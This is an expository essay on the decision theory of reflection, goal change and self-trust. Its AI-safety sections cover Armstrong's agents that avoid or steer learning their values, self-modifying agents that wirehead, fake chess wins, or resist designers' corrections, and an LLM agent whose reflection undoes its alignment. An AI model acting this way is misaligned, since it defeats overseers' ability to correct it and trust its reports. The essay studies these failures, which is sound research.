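Suppose the woman rates the new job at 6 and her old one at 5. She then notices that the new firm would let her join either the design team or the sales team. She expects to rate one of them at 9 and the other at 3, with no idea which, so the new job is still worth 6 on average. Once she has worked out which team she prefers, she can join the one she rates at 9, a gain of 3 from thinking longer.

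This gain is strictly positive, whereas Good's theorem guarantees only that free information won't lower expected utility. The strict gain depends on refining the act that already looks best. If she instead distinguished two ways of keeping her old job, worth 5.5 and 4.5, she would still take the new one and gain nothing. She also has to be able to choose between the versions. If the firm assigned people to teams by lot, knowing which team she preferred wouldn't help her here.

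Refinement can also help someone whose values conflict. Suppose a friend asks what you think of his bad novel. It would be honest to tell him but kinder to say nothing, and you may have no idea how much kindness a given amount of honesty is worth. Reflection might reveal a way of telling him that is more honest than silence and also kinder, because it saves him from sending the book to publishers. You could then choose it without deciding how to weigh the two values. London and Mohseni prove only that this has some probability of happening, provided you don't rule it out beforehand.

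They extend the result to games, where learning facts can hurt a player because opponents react to it. In a game where each player's gain is the other's loss, refining one player's act raises the total payoff in the best equilibrium on average, if the refinement might reveal a version that both prefer. Only the total is expected to rise, so the player who did the thinking may not be the one who gains. In the bargaining version, both sides expect to gain, as the arborist and the baker do, provided they might turn out to weigh the newly distinguished parts differently.

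### Discovering a preference and swallowing one

The theorem uses the later self's ratings to evaluate the later choice. The earlier self has reason to accept this standard only if those ratings reveal what it already cared about. London and Mohseni therefore restrict their claim to agents that are specifying more precisely the commitments they already endorse. They set aside experiences that transform what someone wants, as having a child might.

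The four conditions can hold even when this restriction is broken. Suppose that, given what the woman already cares about, one team is worth 9 to her and the other 3, but she doesn't know which is which. She could reflect until she finds out. She could take a pill that makes her love one team at random and dislike the other. Or she could take a perverse pill, which makes her love whichever team suits her existing concerns worse. In each case she expects to rate one team at 9 and the other at 3, and each team is equally likely to get the 9, so all four conditions hold.

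| How she comes to prefer a team | Her later rating of her choice | Its average value to the earlier self | Gain over taking the job unrefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection finds the better team | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| A pill picks a team at random | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A perverse pill picks the worse team | 9 | 3 | −3 |

Only the first row meets a stronger condition, which is that the earlier self must already rate design at 9 when she supposes that she will later rate it at 9. Someone who expects to reflect meets this condition because her later rating would be good evidence about what suits her. Someone who expects the random pill doesn't, because she would still rate design at 6 on the same supposition. The Strong Reflection Principle applies the same condition to beliefs.

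The weaker condition in the theorem still detects some pills. Suppose a pill always makes people love sales and leaves their opinion of design unchanged. Before taking it, the woman would expect to rate the new job at 7.5 afterwards, the average of 9 and 6, although she rates it at 6 now. If she can predict this rise, either she should raise her rating today or the change isn't a refinement. The recruiter's lunches would probably fail this test, but equally arbitrary advice from a friend would pass if she couldn't foresee which way it would push her.

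Real reflection may be partly discovery and partly like the perverse pill. If a fraction m of it is like the pill, reflection is worth 3 − 6m, so she should reflect as long as m is below a half. If that fraction is random rather than perverse, reflection is worth 3 − 3m, which is never negative.

People may not have settled preferences to discover. The woman may have had no preference between design and sales until she thought about it, so her reflection may have partly created one. That seems harmless by her earlier standard, provided she was indifferent before. She loses something only if the new preference displaces a concern she already had.

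### Steering what one learns to want

An agent that knows its goals are provisional may also try to influence how they develop. Someone who half wants to leave her job can ask a friend who left his and has never regretted it, and she can ask him on a Friday evening, when she is likely to be tired of work. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines this problem in agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent might ask leading questions, wait until its teachers were tired, or bribe them to give the answer it preferred.

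In Armstrong's Cake or Death example, named after a comedy sketch, an agent is unsure whether it ought to bake people cakes or kill them, and gives each view a probability of 1/2. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts for 1 if producing it is right. Before acting, the agent can ask which view is right.

| How the agent evaluates its options | Ask first | Don't ask |
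|---|---|---|
| By its present 50–50 mix of values, whatever it learns | 1 | 1.5 |
| By whichever value it will then know to be right | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, but it foresees that the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent predicts that if it hears "cake" it will bake one cake, which is worth only 0.5 under its current mix of values. It therefore prefers not to ask and causes three deaths. Armstrong regards this as a mistake that is easy to make in a formula and that leads an agent to resist learning. In the second row, the agent avoids the mistake by judging each future act by the values it will have learned are right.

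Whether the first row is a mistake depends on what the 50–50 mix means. If the agent is unsure which value is right, it should ask, because the answer gives it information. If it instead cares about both values and gives each half weight, it would be right to avoid a conversation that would leave it caring about only one, even though the probabilities and payoffs are the same in both cases.

The problem in the third row is subtler. The agent is sure that if it asks, someone will tell it "cake is moral", but until it asks, it remains undecided. It therefore doesn't ask, and causes three deaths. If it could make three cakes as easily as cause one death, it would instead want to hear "cake", and would give up some utility to make sure somebody said it. Such an agent acts as if the answer makes a value right, when it should treat the answer only as information about which value is right.

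Armstrong's first remedy, a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics, forbids actions that would change the probability the agent expects to assign, after learning, to any value being right. Under this rule, an agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already believe that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. The rule resembles the first condition in London and Mohseni's theorem and is too weak for a similar reason.

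Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to make. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of the easier one, which has an even chance of being right, so its expected utility is 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the harder one is right. If the agent listens, it will make one of the harder thing and get a utility of 1. It would therefore rather not listen, even though listening leaves the overall probabilities of cake and death at 1/2 each. To prevent this, Armstrong strengthens the rule so that it holds conditional on any fact. Given that death is easier to make, for example, the agent must assign the same probability to death being right whether or not it plans to listen. If it knows what the source would say, that probability is zero, so it gains nothing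 by refusing to listen.

An agent that obeys the stronger rule will never accept a loss to avoid learning about its values, and it will seek that knowledge when it would improve its decisions. But Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent, and he suspects the rule may be too strict to be useful if it has to hold for every fact.

His second remedy gives up the idea that there is a right value to discover. When the agent's goals change from u to v, its score becomes

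v − E(v | the goals change) + E(u | the goals stay the same),

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. Suppose the agent expects 10 by its old goals if it keeps them, and 4 by the new goals if it adopts them. After the change its score is v − 4 + 10, which averages 10. If it could arrange to adopt some third set of goals that would yield 50, the score would again average 10. It therefore has no reason to hasten the change, prevent it or steer it, and once the change has happened it pursues the new goals wholeheartedly.

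An indifferent agent plans as if its goals will never change, even when it knows they will. For example, it will turn down 5 units of something it values today to get 6 next week, even though its goals will have changed by then and it won't collect them. It will also sacrifice anything it may come to value for a tiny gain by its present goals. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference, though perhaps an undesirable one. He adds that the agent might neglect the mechanism that updates its goals, or create other agents that lack it. The agent also has no reason of its own to spend time reflecting on whether its goals are right, because the formula cancels whatever it would gain by doing so.

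### Good conduct that reflection might undo

Someone who has always kept her promises without asking why might reflect and decide that a promise matters only when somebody is relying on it. By her own standards, she has improved on a crude rule. But if she promised to attend a friend's party and then skips it because she thinks nobody was relying on her to come, the friend may think she has become less trustworthy.

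*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) considers how reflection could change the goals of AI agents built on language models. It imagines a future version of Anthropic's Claude that is initially helpful, harmless and honest, has no hidden aim, and reasons at length about complicated tasks. Asked to evaluate a product, the agent first sorts the reviews into real and fake. It then asks itself why it was sorting them, and returns to the evaluation. When the evaluation is finished, it asks why it was doing that, and remembers that the user requested it. It would usually stop there and hand over the results, but it could also ask why it does what users request. Its training has left it with a disposition to comply but no clear statement of the purpose of complying.

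It would be hard to build a capable agent that never reconsidered its subgoals. Such an agent would keep pursuing hopeless approaches, though an agent that reconsidered every few seconds would finish nothing. An efficient agent reconsiders a subgoal when doing so would change what it does next. If this habit were general enough, the agent would also tend to question any good conduct that wouldn't survive reflection, because reconsidering that conduct would change what it does next.

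The agent's conclusions are hard to foresee. It might decide that its goal really is to follow instructions, or to be helpful, harmless and honest as its developers intended, or it might decide that harmlessness outweighs the rest and requires forcing people to be safe. The post attributes this uncertainty to the imagined situations that reasoning brings in. An agent that asks how its goals would apply if it ran the world is considering a case far from anything in its training, so its developers can't infer the answer from its good behaviour in ordinary cases.

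A change in goals through reflection could be a correction or a corruption, depending on the standard. Training may have given the agent goals that differ from what its developers intended, in ways that ordinary tasks never reveal. If the agent discovers this by reflecting, it has learned what it already cared about, and by London and Mohseni's theorem it could expect to gain from doing so. Its developers, however, would lose a well-behaved system. They were depending on the agent not having thought things through, so a proof that reflection benefits the agent would not reassure them.

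The argument is open to doubt because it needs all four of its steps to hold: long tasks require reconsidering subgoals, the habit spreads to basic goals, nobody manages to restrain it, and the conclusions are bad. If each step had an independent probability of 80 per cent, the probability of all four holding would be about 41 per cent. People are also a partial counterexample, since they readily drop a method that isn't working, yet many finish a degree long after it has stopped serving any of their purposes.

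That comparison may be too reassuring, because people usually reconsider after a failure, and ordinary life plans seldom fail outright. An agent working on unsolved research problems would fail constantly, so it would have more occasions to question what it was doing. Its developers could try to let it reconsider its methods but not its basic goals. That restriction would make the agent slow to notice mistakes made early in a project, a serious handicap in research. Reflection also probably doesn't have to work as it does in moral philosophy, where people find a conflict between two intuitions and give one up. An artificial agent might feel no need to resolve such conflicts.

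The evidence is thin. In September 2025, the post's author could find no experiment that directly tested what happens when language models reason about their goals. The closest one tested whether models of the GPT-4 era moved sensibly from subgoals to the goals above them, but not what they would do on reaching their highest goals. In anecdotes of long conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. These show that a model's professed goals can shift over a conversation, but the user in each one may have led the model there, much as the recruiter did with the job-seeker. The author is unsure how likely the danger is, and thinks an agent's training in good conduct might hold for long enough to be useful.

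Reflection might also make goals harder to change. An agent with several open-ended goals may realize that they compete for its time, and that a later self could drop any of them. It then has a reason to rank them and bind its later selves to the ranking. The author once hoped this would happen early and lock in the goals developers had given the agent. He now thinks this unlikely by default, because an agent about to make its priorities permanent has good reason to examine them first.

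## Predicting one's own later choices and deciding when to stop

An agent that expects its goals or judgement to change has to account for its likely later self when it plans. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described three kinds of planner. One overlooks the problem and assumes its later self will follow the plan. Another predicts what its later self will do and picks the best plan that the later self will follow. The third binds its later self by removing options or attaching penalties to them.

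### Obeying, predicting and binding

Strotz studied people who give less weight to satisfactions further in the future. Suppose someone has €120 to spend over three days. Her satisfaction on each day is the logarithm of what she spends, and she gives today a weight of 1 and each later day a weight of 1/2. On the first day, her best plan is to spend €60 that day and €30 on each of the others. But when the second day comes, it has a weight of 1, so she splits the remaining €60 into €40 and €20. Strotz showed that people can count on sticking to their plans only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each further day, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4.

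She can bind herself to her plan, for example by giving a friend €30 to keep until the third day. Predicting that tomorrow's self will spend two thirds of whatever is left doesn't help her, because €60 is still the best amount to spend today.

Prediction is more useful in the two-plan example because the agent can fall back on the safe act. Suppose again that the later self has opposite goals with probability q. The agent can also give up 1 unit of payoff to set up an arrangement that carries out plan A if the claim proves true and plan B if it proves false, whatever the later self wants. The table gives each planner's average payoff. The planner who assumes the later self will obey always expects a payoff of 10.

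| Chance of opposite goals, q | Assumes obedience | Predicts | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

Binding is best here whenever q is above 0.05. Strotz gave examples of people binding themselves, such as joining savings clubs that pay poor interest, and his own choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He wondered why people don't do it more, and suggested that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will accept a loss to keep their options open.

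In the example, the arrangement might make the agent carry out the losing plan because the agent described the claim badly or because the plans have changed since. If this happens with probability u, binding is worth 9 − 20u, which is better than relying on the later self only if u is below q − 0.05. An agent that binds itself therefore has to trust its foresight more than its later judgement. That trust is hard to justify when the agent is thinking because it doesn't know what it will find.

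To predict her later choices, an agent has to know how much self-control she will have. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) models an agent who can find this out without effort but may keep putting it off. In each period she can learn about her self-control, work towards a task, or do nothing. In the paper's example, she would go to university now if she knew that her preferences were consistent over time, and start an apprenticeship now if she knew that they weren't. Since she thinks they probably are, she plans to go to university next year. She may make the same plan again next year, and may never train for anything.

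Not learning harms the earlier self here because the task never gets done, whereas it helps her in the models of strategic ignorance described earlier. The problem disappears if she can commit herself to later actions. When learning is free, the problem also doesn't arise under simple present bias, where each self favours only its own day. It arises only if the later selves also disagree with one another.

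*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) finds a similar failure in language models. Because of the structure of its training data, a model trained to predict text can simulate an agent that is systematically wrong about its own future actions. Training the model further on the output of its simulated agents often fixes this.

An agent can also mispredict its own choices when nothing tempts it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, note that an agent that always looks a fixed distance ahead makes plans it won't keep. Suppose each minute of thinking adds 1 to the value of the final decision, and the agent cares only about what it receives within the next hour. At noon, its best plan is to think until one o'clock and then act. But at half past twelve, its best plan is to think until half past one, so it keeps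 postponing the decision and never acts. If it instead cares about everything up to a fixed final moment, it can make a plan it will keep by working backwards from that moment and predicting what its later self would actually choose at each step.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the utility function or the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will have at the next step. They compare three ways of valuing such actions, all of which add up expected future utility and give later steps less weight. The three differ in which utility function they apply to future steps and which policy they assume the agent will follow.

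Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose, for illustration, that proper play earns 0.6 per move, an agent that no longer cares about winning earns 0.1, and each move counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. The highest possible total is then 10.

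| Agent | Judges later steps by | Expects later actions to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will then have | Either policy; the result is the same | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will then have | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing it, because it expects to keep playing well however it modifies itself, so it may type the command by accident. The realistic agent recognizes that it would play badly if its score were guaranteed, so it doesn't change its goal.

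The ignorant agent corresponds to Strotz's planner who assumes he will follow his plan later. The realistic agent predicts its later choices and also selects the policy that will make them, so it can bind itself without giving anything up. Strotz has no counterpart to the hedonistic agent, because all his planners judge the future by their present preferences. In the two-plan example, suppose thinking is certain to reverse the agent's goals. The ignorant agent values thinking at 10, because it expects to pick the right plan. The hedonistic agent also values it at 10, because the later self will be pleased with the plan it picks. The realistic agent values it at −10 and takes the safe act.

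Everitt and colleagues prove that the realistic agent is safe, meaning that every policy it adopts will keep choosing optimally by its original utility function. If a new policy would do worse than the current one after some observation the agent considers possible, keeping the current one would have a higher expected value, so adopting the new one wouldn't be optimal. This is a case of tiling, in which an agent has no incentive to change its design in its later selves. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. The chess player, for example, might adopt a policy that plays terribly from positions its own moves rule out.

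The proof assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what each modification would do to it. It also doesn't cover other ways of cheating. A realistic agent won't change its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

The realistic agent is safe only in the sense that it keeps its original goal, which may be the wrong one. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix the mistake. If they intended it to learn its values through changes to that function, it will want to become an agent that no longer learns, much as Armstrong's agent preferred not to ask whether cake or death was right. The realistic agent may even stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility, although exploring would have corrected its beliefs. It still welcomes reflection that tells it more about what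 it already cares about, but it treats every other change of goal as a corruption.

### A rule for when to stop

A realistic agent can work out how long to think if it can estimate the danger. Suppose each step of thought corrupts it with probability h, and that a corrupted self brings a payoff of −D. If the agent is still sound after t steps and acts then, it gets V(t). One more step, followed by acting, is worth (1 − h)V(t + 1) − hD. This is more than V(t) only if

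V(t + 1) − V(t) > (h / (1 − h)) × (V(t) + D).

The left side is what the next step adds if it goes well. The right side includes both D and V(t), the value of the thinking already done, because the agent could lose both. Continuing therefore becomes harder to justify as the agent's conclusions improve. The two-plan example has a single step, with V(0) = 2, V(1) = 10 and D = 10. Under the rule, the agent should think if h is below 0.4, the same threshold as before.

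Suppose that V(t) = 10(1 − 2^−t), so sound thinking is worth 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, and that D is 40. At h = 0.02, the next step is worth taking only if it adds more than about 0.8 at the start, or about 1.0 after three steps. The first three steps add 5, 2.5 and 1.25, but the fourth would add only 0.625, so the agent takes three. It takes one step at h = 0.10 and none at h = 0.12. Before it starts, the agent expects the following payoffs.

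| Steps planned | h = 0.02 | h = 0.10 | h = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | −1.5 | −3.2 |
| 3 | 5.9 | −4.5 | −6.8 |
| 4 | 5.5 | −7.6 | −10.4 |

The number of steps the agent takes depends heavily on D. If corruption only wasted the effort (D = 0), the agent would take three steps at h = 0.10 instead of one. If D were 400, it wouldn't take even the first step unless h was below about 0.012.

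The rule assumes that the agent knows h and that h stays the same from step to step. If the agent becomes easier to corrupt as it tires, it should stop sooner. The rule also assumes that each step adds less than the one before. If this is false, the rule can make the agent stop too early, as the one-step value of computation does in the example of the two lemmas. The model treats the risk of corruption as the only downside of thinking. If each step also lowers the agent's payoff by c, the right side grows by c/(1 − h).

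Two more assumptions are that stopping ends the danger, which is true only if the agent acts at once, and that the agent cannot detect corruption. If it could audit itself, as in the example of the steered search, some corrupted selves would do less damage and it could justify thinking for longer.

### Why the limit has to come first

The agent cannot rely on applying the rule after every step, because a corrupted self would apply it with different inputs. If its goals have changed, it regards a self with the new goals as sound, so it values that outcome at V(t + 1) instead of −D. If its judgement is distorted, it may be certain that nothing has gone wrong and set h at zero. Either self will want another step for as long as V(t) is rising, and in the example V(t) rises forever.

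This matters mainly because corruption may remove the agent's caution first. If corruption always did its full damage at once, the agent would already have lost the 40 by the time it chose badly. Suppose h is 0.02, and after three steps the agent stops believing in the risk but is otherwise sound. If it carries on to 20 steps, the expected payoff, as seen from the start, falls from 5.9 to −6.6. The agent should therefore fix the number of steps before it begins. In this model it loses nothing by doing so, because a sound agent would calculate the same limit later. In practice it may lose something, since interim results can show that a question is easier or harder than it looked.

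Strotz gives similar advice about money. He would trust a person to decide today how much to save and spend for the rest of their life, as long as the plan didn't take effect for a couple of years. Saving under such a plan wouldn't mean giving up anything the person could have now.

### Keeping a resolution

A limit is useful only if something makes the later self observe it. A timer that triggers the safe act would do, but an agent without one has to rely on a resolution. The philosopher Richard Holton has argued that it can be rational to keep a resolution even if one would abandon it on thinking it over. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, separates two principles that are easy to confuse:

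- **Weak Link:** I shouldn't form an intention if I now believe that, when the time comes, I should rationally reconsider and revise it.
- **Strong Link:** I shouldn't form an intention if I now believe that, *if* I were to reconsider it when the time came, I should rationally revise it.

Suppose a man who has resolved to stop smoking is going to a party. He knows that if he reconsidered there, one cigarette would seem harmless, and smoking it would be right by the standards he would have at that moment. Under the Strong Link, he shouldn't have made the resolution. The Weak Link allows it, as long as he has no obligation to reconsider at the party. Holton argues that he has none, because temptation changes people's judgement as well as their desires. A person with a habit of not reconsidering such resolutions does better than one who evaluates each cigarette on its merits.

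Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, adds a condition. A person may commit to an act that will look worse than some alternative when the time comes, and then consider only options compatible with the commitment, if she expects her life to go better than it would have gone with no commitment. Suppose a friend lends you money only because she is sure you will repay it. When repayment is due, you would be better off keeping the money, but even if you repay it, you are better off than if you had never borrowed. A thinker who has promised herself to stop after three steps can apply the same test. She should ask whether having the limit is better than never having set one, rather than whether a fourth step looks attractive now.

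The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* reports his view that resisting temptation uses up willpower, much as resisting a physical force uses up muscular energy. If he is right, a limit that the agent has to defend repeatedly is less reliable than one it has to defend once.

*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) argues, against Holton, that if the smoker does reopen the question and decides to smoke, acting on the new judgement can still be irrational. His resolute self's disagreement may be a reason to doubt that judgement, as disagreement with another person can be. This amounts to treating the conclusion as evidence instead of following it, and the smoker knows that people at parties tend to reach this conclusion whether or not it is true.

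The obvious objection to a habit of not reconsidering is that it prevents good changes of mind as well as bad ones. Suppose the woman with the job offer resolves on Sunday to turn it down, but wants to think again on Thursday, after dinner with the recruiter. If reopening the question for a good reason would gain her 6, and reopening it because of the dinner would lose her 4, she should reopen it only if the chance that her reason is good is above 40 per cent. But she has to estimate that chance after the dinner, which may have biased her judgment.

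She could decide on Sunday that only new facts about the world, such as a higher salary, can reopen the question, which would rule out a warmer feeling about the title. This rule works well against recruiters but badly when she needs to correct her own reasoning. If she notices on Thursday that she added up the two pension schemes wrongly, she ought to reconsider, even though she has learned nothing new about the world. An agent that is thinking to remove logical uncertainty learns only things of this kind. A better rule might admit any correction that she can write down and check again on Friday morning. That would allow the pension correction and exclude most of the dinner's effects, but it would also exclude any good reason that she can't yet put into words.

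### Small errors that grow

The stopping rule treats corruption as a sudden event, but an agent can also drift. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to the safety of the realistic agent if it is slightly imperfect. They consider an agent whose choices, seen from the start, achieve an expected utility within ε of the best possible. Each step can bring a utility of at most 1, and each counts for γ times as much as the one before. Tětek and colleagues prove that the value the agent has lost by step t, looking forward from that step, can be as large as

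ε / γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), at which point it has lost everything. Suppose γ is 0.9, so the maximum is 10, and ε is 0.1.

| Step | Largest possible loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 6.1 |
| 45 | 10 (everything) |

This is because the agent gives almost no weight to what happens so far ahead. At the start, a loss of 10 at step 45 counts for less than 0.1, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.1 may turn itself into something useless from that step on. Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing such an agent, which acts perfectly for a fixed number of steps and always badly after that.

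The losses from other imperfections, such as slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor, stay within a fixed bound if the agent optimizes perfectly. For example, if its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 in total, however long it runs. Such an agent protects its slightly wrong goals as carefully as it would protect the right ones. A careless optimizer lacks this protection because it may choose its successor carelessly, and that successor may be even more careless.

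The loss never exceeds ε when measured by the earlier self's discounted utility, so there is hardly any misalignment by the definition used so far. The result is alarming, though, if the agent discounts the future only because the distant future is too hard to calculate, and would mind ruining it. It is also a worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct it, and they don't claim that every such agent will decline this badly. They considered whether it would help the agent to know about its own imperfection, but in their model it would reason about that imperfection with the same margin of error.

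### Selves that expect the worst of each other

An agent that takes these concerns seriously may come to distrust its later selves too much. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post from the MATS research programme, describes how such distrust can sustain itself. One of its characters, Dean, thinks of himself as hard-working and stays up late to prove it. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't believe tomorrow's Dean would make use of the rest. Another, Charlie, trusts her later selves but would feel guilty about resting after an unproductive day, so she also stays up and has another unproductive day.

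The post models an agent as a series of selves that repeatedly face the same choice. They all want to maximize the same discounted sum of rewards, and each has beliefs about how its successors will act. The post calls the agent locally rational if each self does the best it can given those beliefs. A locally rational agent can still get a poor result even if its beliefs are correct.

In a made-up illustration, the two-plan example repeats every day. Each day's self can take the safe act and get 2, think and get 10, or do nothing and get 0. Each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. The selves have settled into a pattern of always taking the safe act, but if any self ever thinks instead, all later selves will do nothing.

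| What today's self expects | Total value |
|---|---|
| Take the safe act, and so do all later selves | 20 |
| Think today, after which later selves do nothing | 10 |
| Every self thinks | 100 |

Today's self can choose only between the first two rows, so it takes the safe act. Every later self does the same, and the agent gets 20 instead of 100, even though no self is mistaken about the others.

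The weak point is the threat, because if one self did stop to think, the next could get 10 by thinking too and would gain nothing by doing nothing. The post raises this doubt itself, and it is serious for selves with shared goals. Suppose all the selves maximize the same discounted sum of bounded rewards and can see what has happened so far. By a standard result in dynamic programming, if no self could gain by changing its own choice alone, *whatever* had happened before, the whole pattern of choices is already the best possible. A trap of this kind therefore needs later selves that would carry out the threat against their own interests. The post suggests that some would, since people do punish beyond what the consequences justify, and an agent might see itself as thoroughly untrustworthy and act accordingly.

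Distrust can also last without threats if one self can't see what another has done. In a second example, suppose the earlier self can prepare careful notes on the two plans and the later self can study them, each losing 1 unit of payoff by doing so. If the notes are good and the later self studies them, the agent chooses the right plan. Otherwise it takes the safe act. The later self can't tell whether the notes are good until it has studied them.

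| | Later self studies the notes | Later self ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self prepares them carefully | 8 | 1 |
| Earlier self doesn't | 1 | 2 |

If each self expects the other not to bother, each is right not to bother, and they get 2 instead of 8. But a little trust is enough to avoid this outcome. The earlier self should prepare the notes if it thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the later self will study them, and the later self should study them if it thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that they are good.

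*On Defecting On Yourself* describes a related pattern in someone who is afraid of poisoned food. Testing one meal is a small nuisance, but the nuisance adds up over a lifetime, and where poisoning is rare she would rather never test than always test. She would most like to test just this meal and never again. But she will have the same wish tomorrow, and if she makes an exception today, she has less reason to expect that she will resist it then. The post concludes that only always testing and never testing are stable. An agent with a limit on its thinking faces the same problem, because at every step it can decide to take one more, just this once.

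*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* conjectures that a shared identity could replace this calculation. A recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because she sees herself as someone who doesn't drink and expects her later selves to see themselves that way too, not because she has worked out how drinking would affect her predictions about herself. The post offers no proof, and an identity can sustain a bad pattern as firmly as a good one, as when Charlie stays up late because she sees herself as a hard worker.

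## Trusting reasoning that cannot be predicted in detail

In the example of the notes, a one-in-eight chance that the later self would study them was enough to make preparing them worthwhile. The earlier self has to base that estimate on general facts about how the later self reasons, because it can't predict that reasoning step by step. In the two-plan example, it may know that the later self will work out which plan wins and take it. It can then value thinking at 10 without knowing whether that plan is A or B.

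An agent should be able to trust its later self to use its intelligence for the agent's goals, even though it can't predict exactly what that later self will do. Demski and Garrabrant call this requirement *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. For example, someone driving to a new city plans the route but leaves each step they will take there to their later self.

Standard decision theory cannot represent this kind of trust, because it assumes an ideal reasoner that knows everything that follows from its beliefs. If such a reasoner knows that its later self will act rationally, it also knows which policy its later self will follow. Only a limited reasoner can know that its later self will be rational without knowing the policy.

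Demski and Garrabrant treat the problem as *robust delegation*, in which an agent hands its goals to a more capable successor. They compare it to royal succession, and see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. The earlier self may be unable to write down exactly what it wants, and it needs the later self to learn things the earlier self doesn't know.

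A loyal later self may also struggle to know what loyalty requires. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a very capable helper trying to serve the goals of a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or may want things that make no sense given how the world works. The helper could also make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing its questions well. A later self that has learned a great deal may see its earlier self in much the same way.

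### Why an agent can't prove that its later proofs are sound

Mathematical proof looks like a good basis for trust, because an agent can rely on a proof it did not foresee. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the act is good, and its later self will use the same axioms. To approve of the later self's choices in advance, the agent needs the general principle that whatever its axioms prove is true. This seems a modest assumption, since the agent already relies on those axioms.

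Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that an agent with consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that whatever its axioms prove is true. By the theorem, if such axioms prove "if these axioms prove S, then S is true", they already prove S. An agent that proved the quoted sentence for every statement S could therefore prove every statement, including contradictions, so its axioms would be inconsistent.

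1. The agent constructs a sentence L that means "if my axioms prove this very sentence, then S is true". Standard techniques make such self-reference possible in arithmetic.
2. Suppose the axioms proved L. They would also prove that they prove L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. From L and the fact that the axioms prove L, S follows. So if the axioms prove L, they prove S.
3. By the starting assumption, if the axioms prove S, then S is true. So if the axioms prove L, then S is true.
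4. The last sentence of step 3 is L itself, so the agent has now proved L.
5. The agent can therefore prove that its axioms prove L, and by step 3, S follows.

The argument works for any S. If the agent trusts its later proofs that plan A wins, it can prove right away that A wins. If it also trusts its later proofs about plan B, it can prove that B wins too, so it believes a contradiction without having done any work on the mathematical claim. A consistent agent can prove "if I prove it, it's true" only for statements it can prove anyway, so this kind of trust gives it no reason to approve of conclusions it hasn't reached. Demski and Garrabrant call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

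*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem outside arithmetic, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. These logics assume that agents know whatever is provable, draw the consequences of what they know, and know that they know it. The argument above used the same three properties. Adding self-referring sentences and the assumption that whatever is known is true makes the logic inconsistent. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

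An agent can sometimes prove that a set of axioms weaker than its own is sound. It could then trust a later self that used the weaker set, but that self could only trust a successor with still weaker axioms. This works poorly for an agent that thinks in order to know more, because each successor can prove less than the one before.

Another option is to approve conclusions individually. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting another agent's judgement about a particular act from accepting every judgement it might make. The problem becomes much easier if the second agent may only think and the first decides whether to act on the result. This arrangement suits an agent that runs a subprocess to search for a proof and checks the proof before acting. It's less useful for trusting a later self, because the earlier self is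 no longer there to check the proof when it is found.

### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) avoids the obstacle by changing what the agent has to prove. In the paper's example, a program is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The designer wants the first program and every later program in the chain of successors to take the chocolate.

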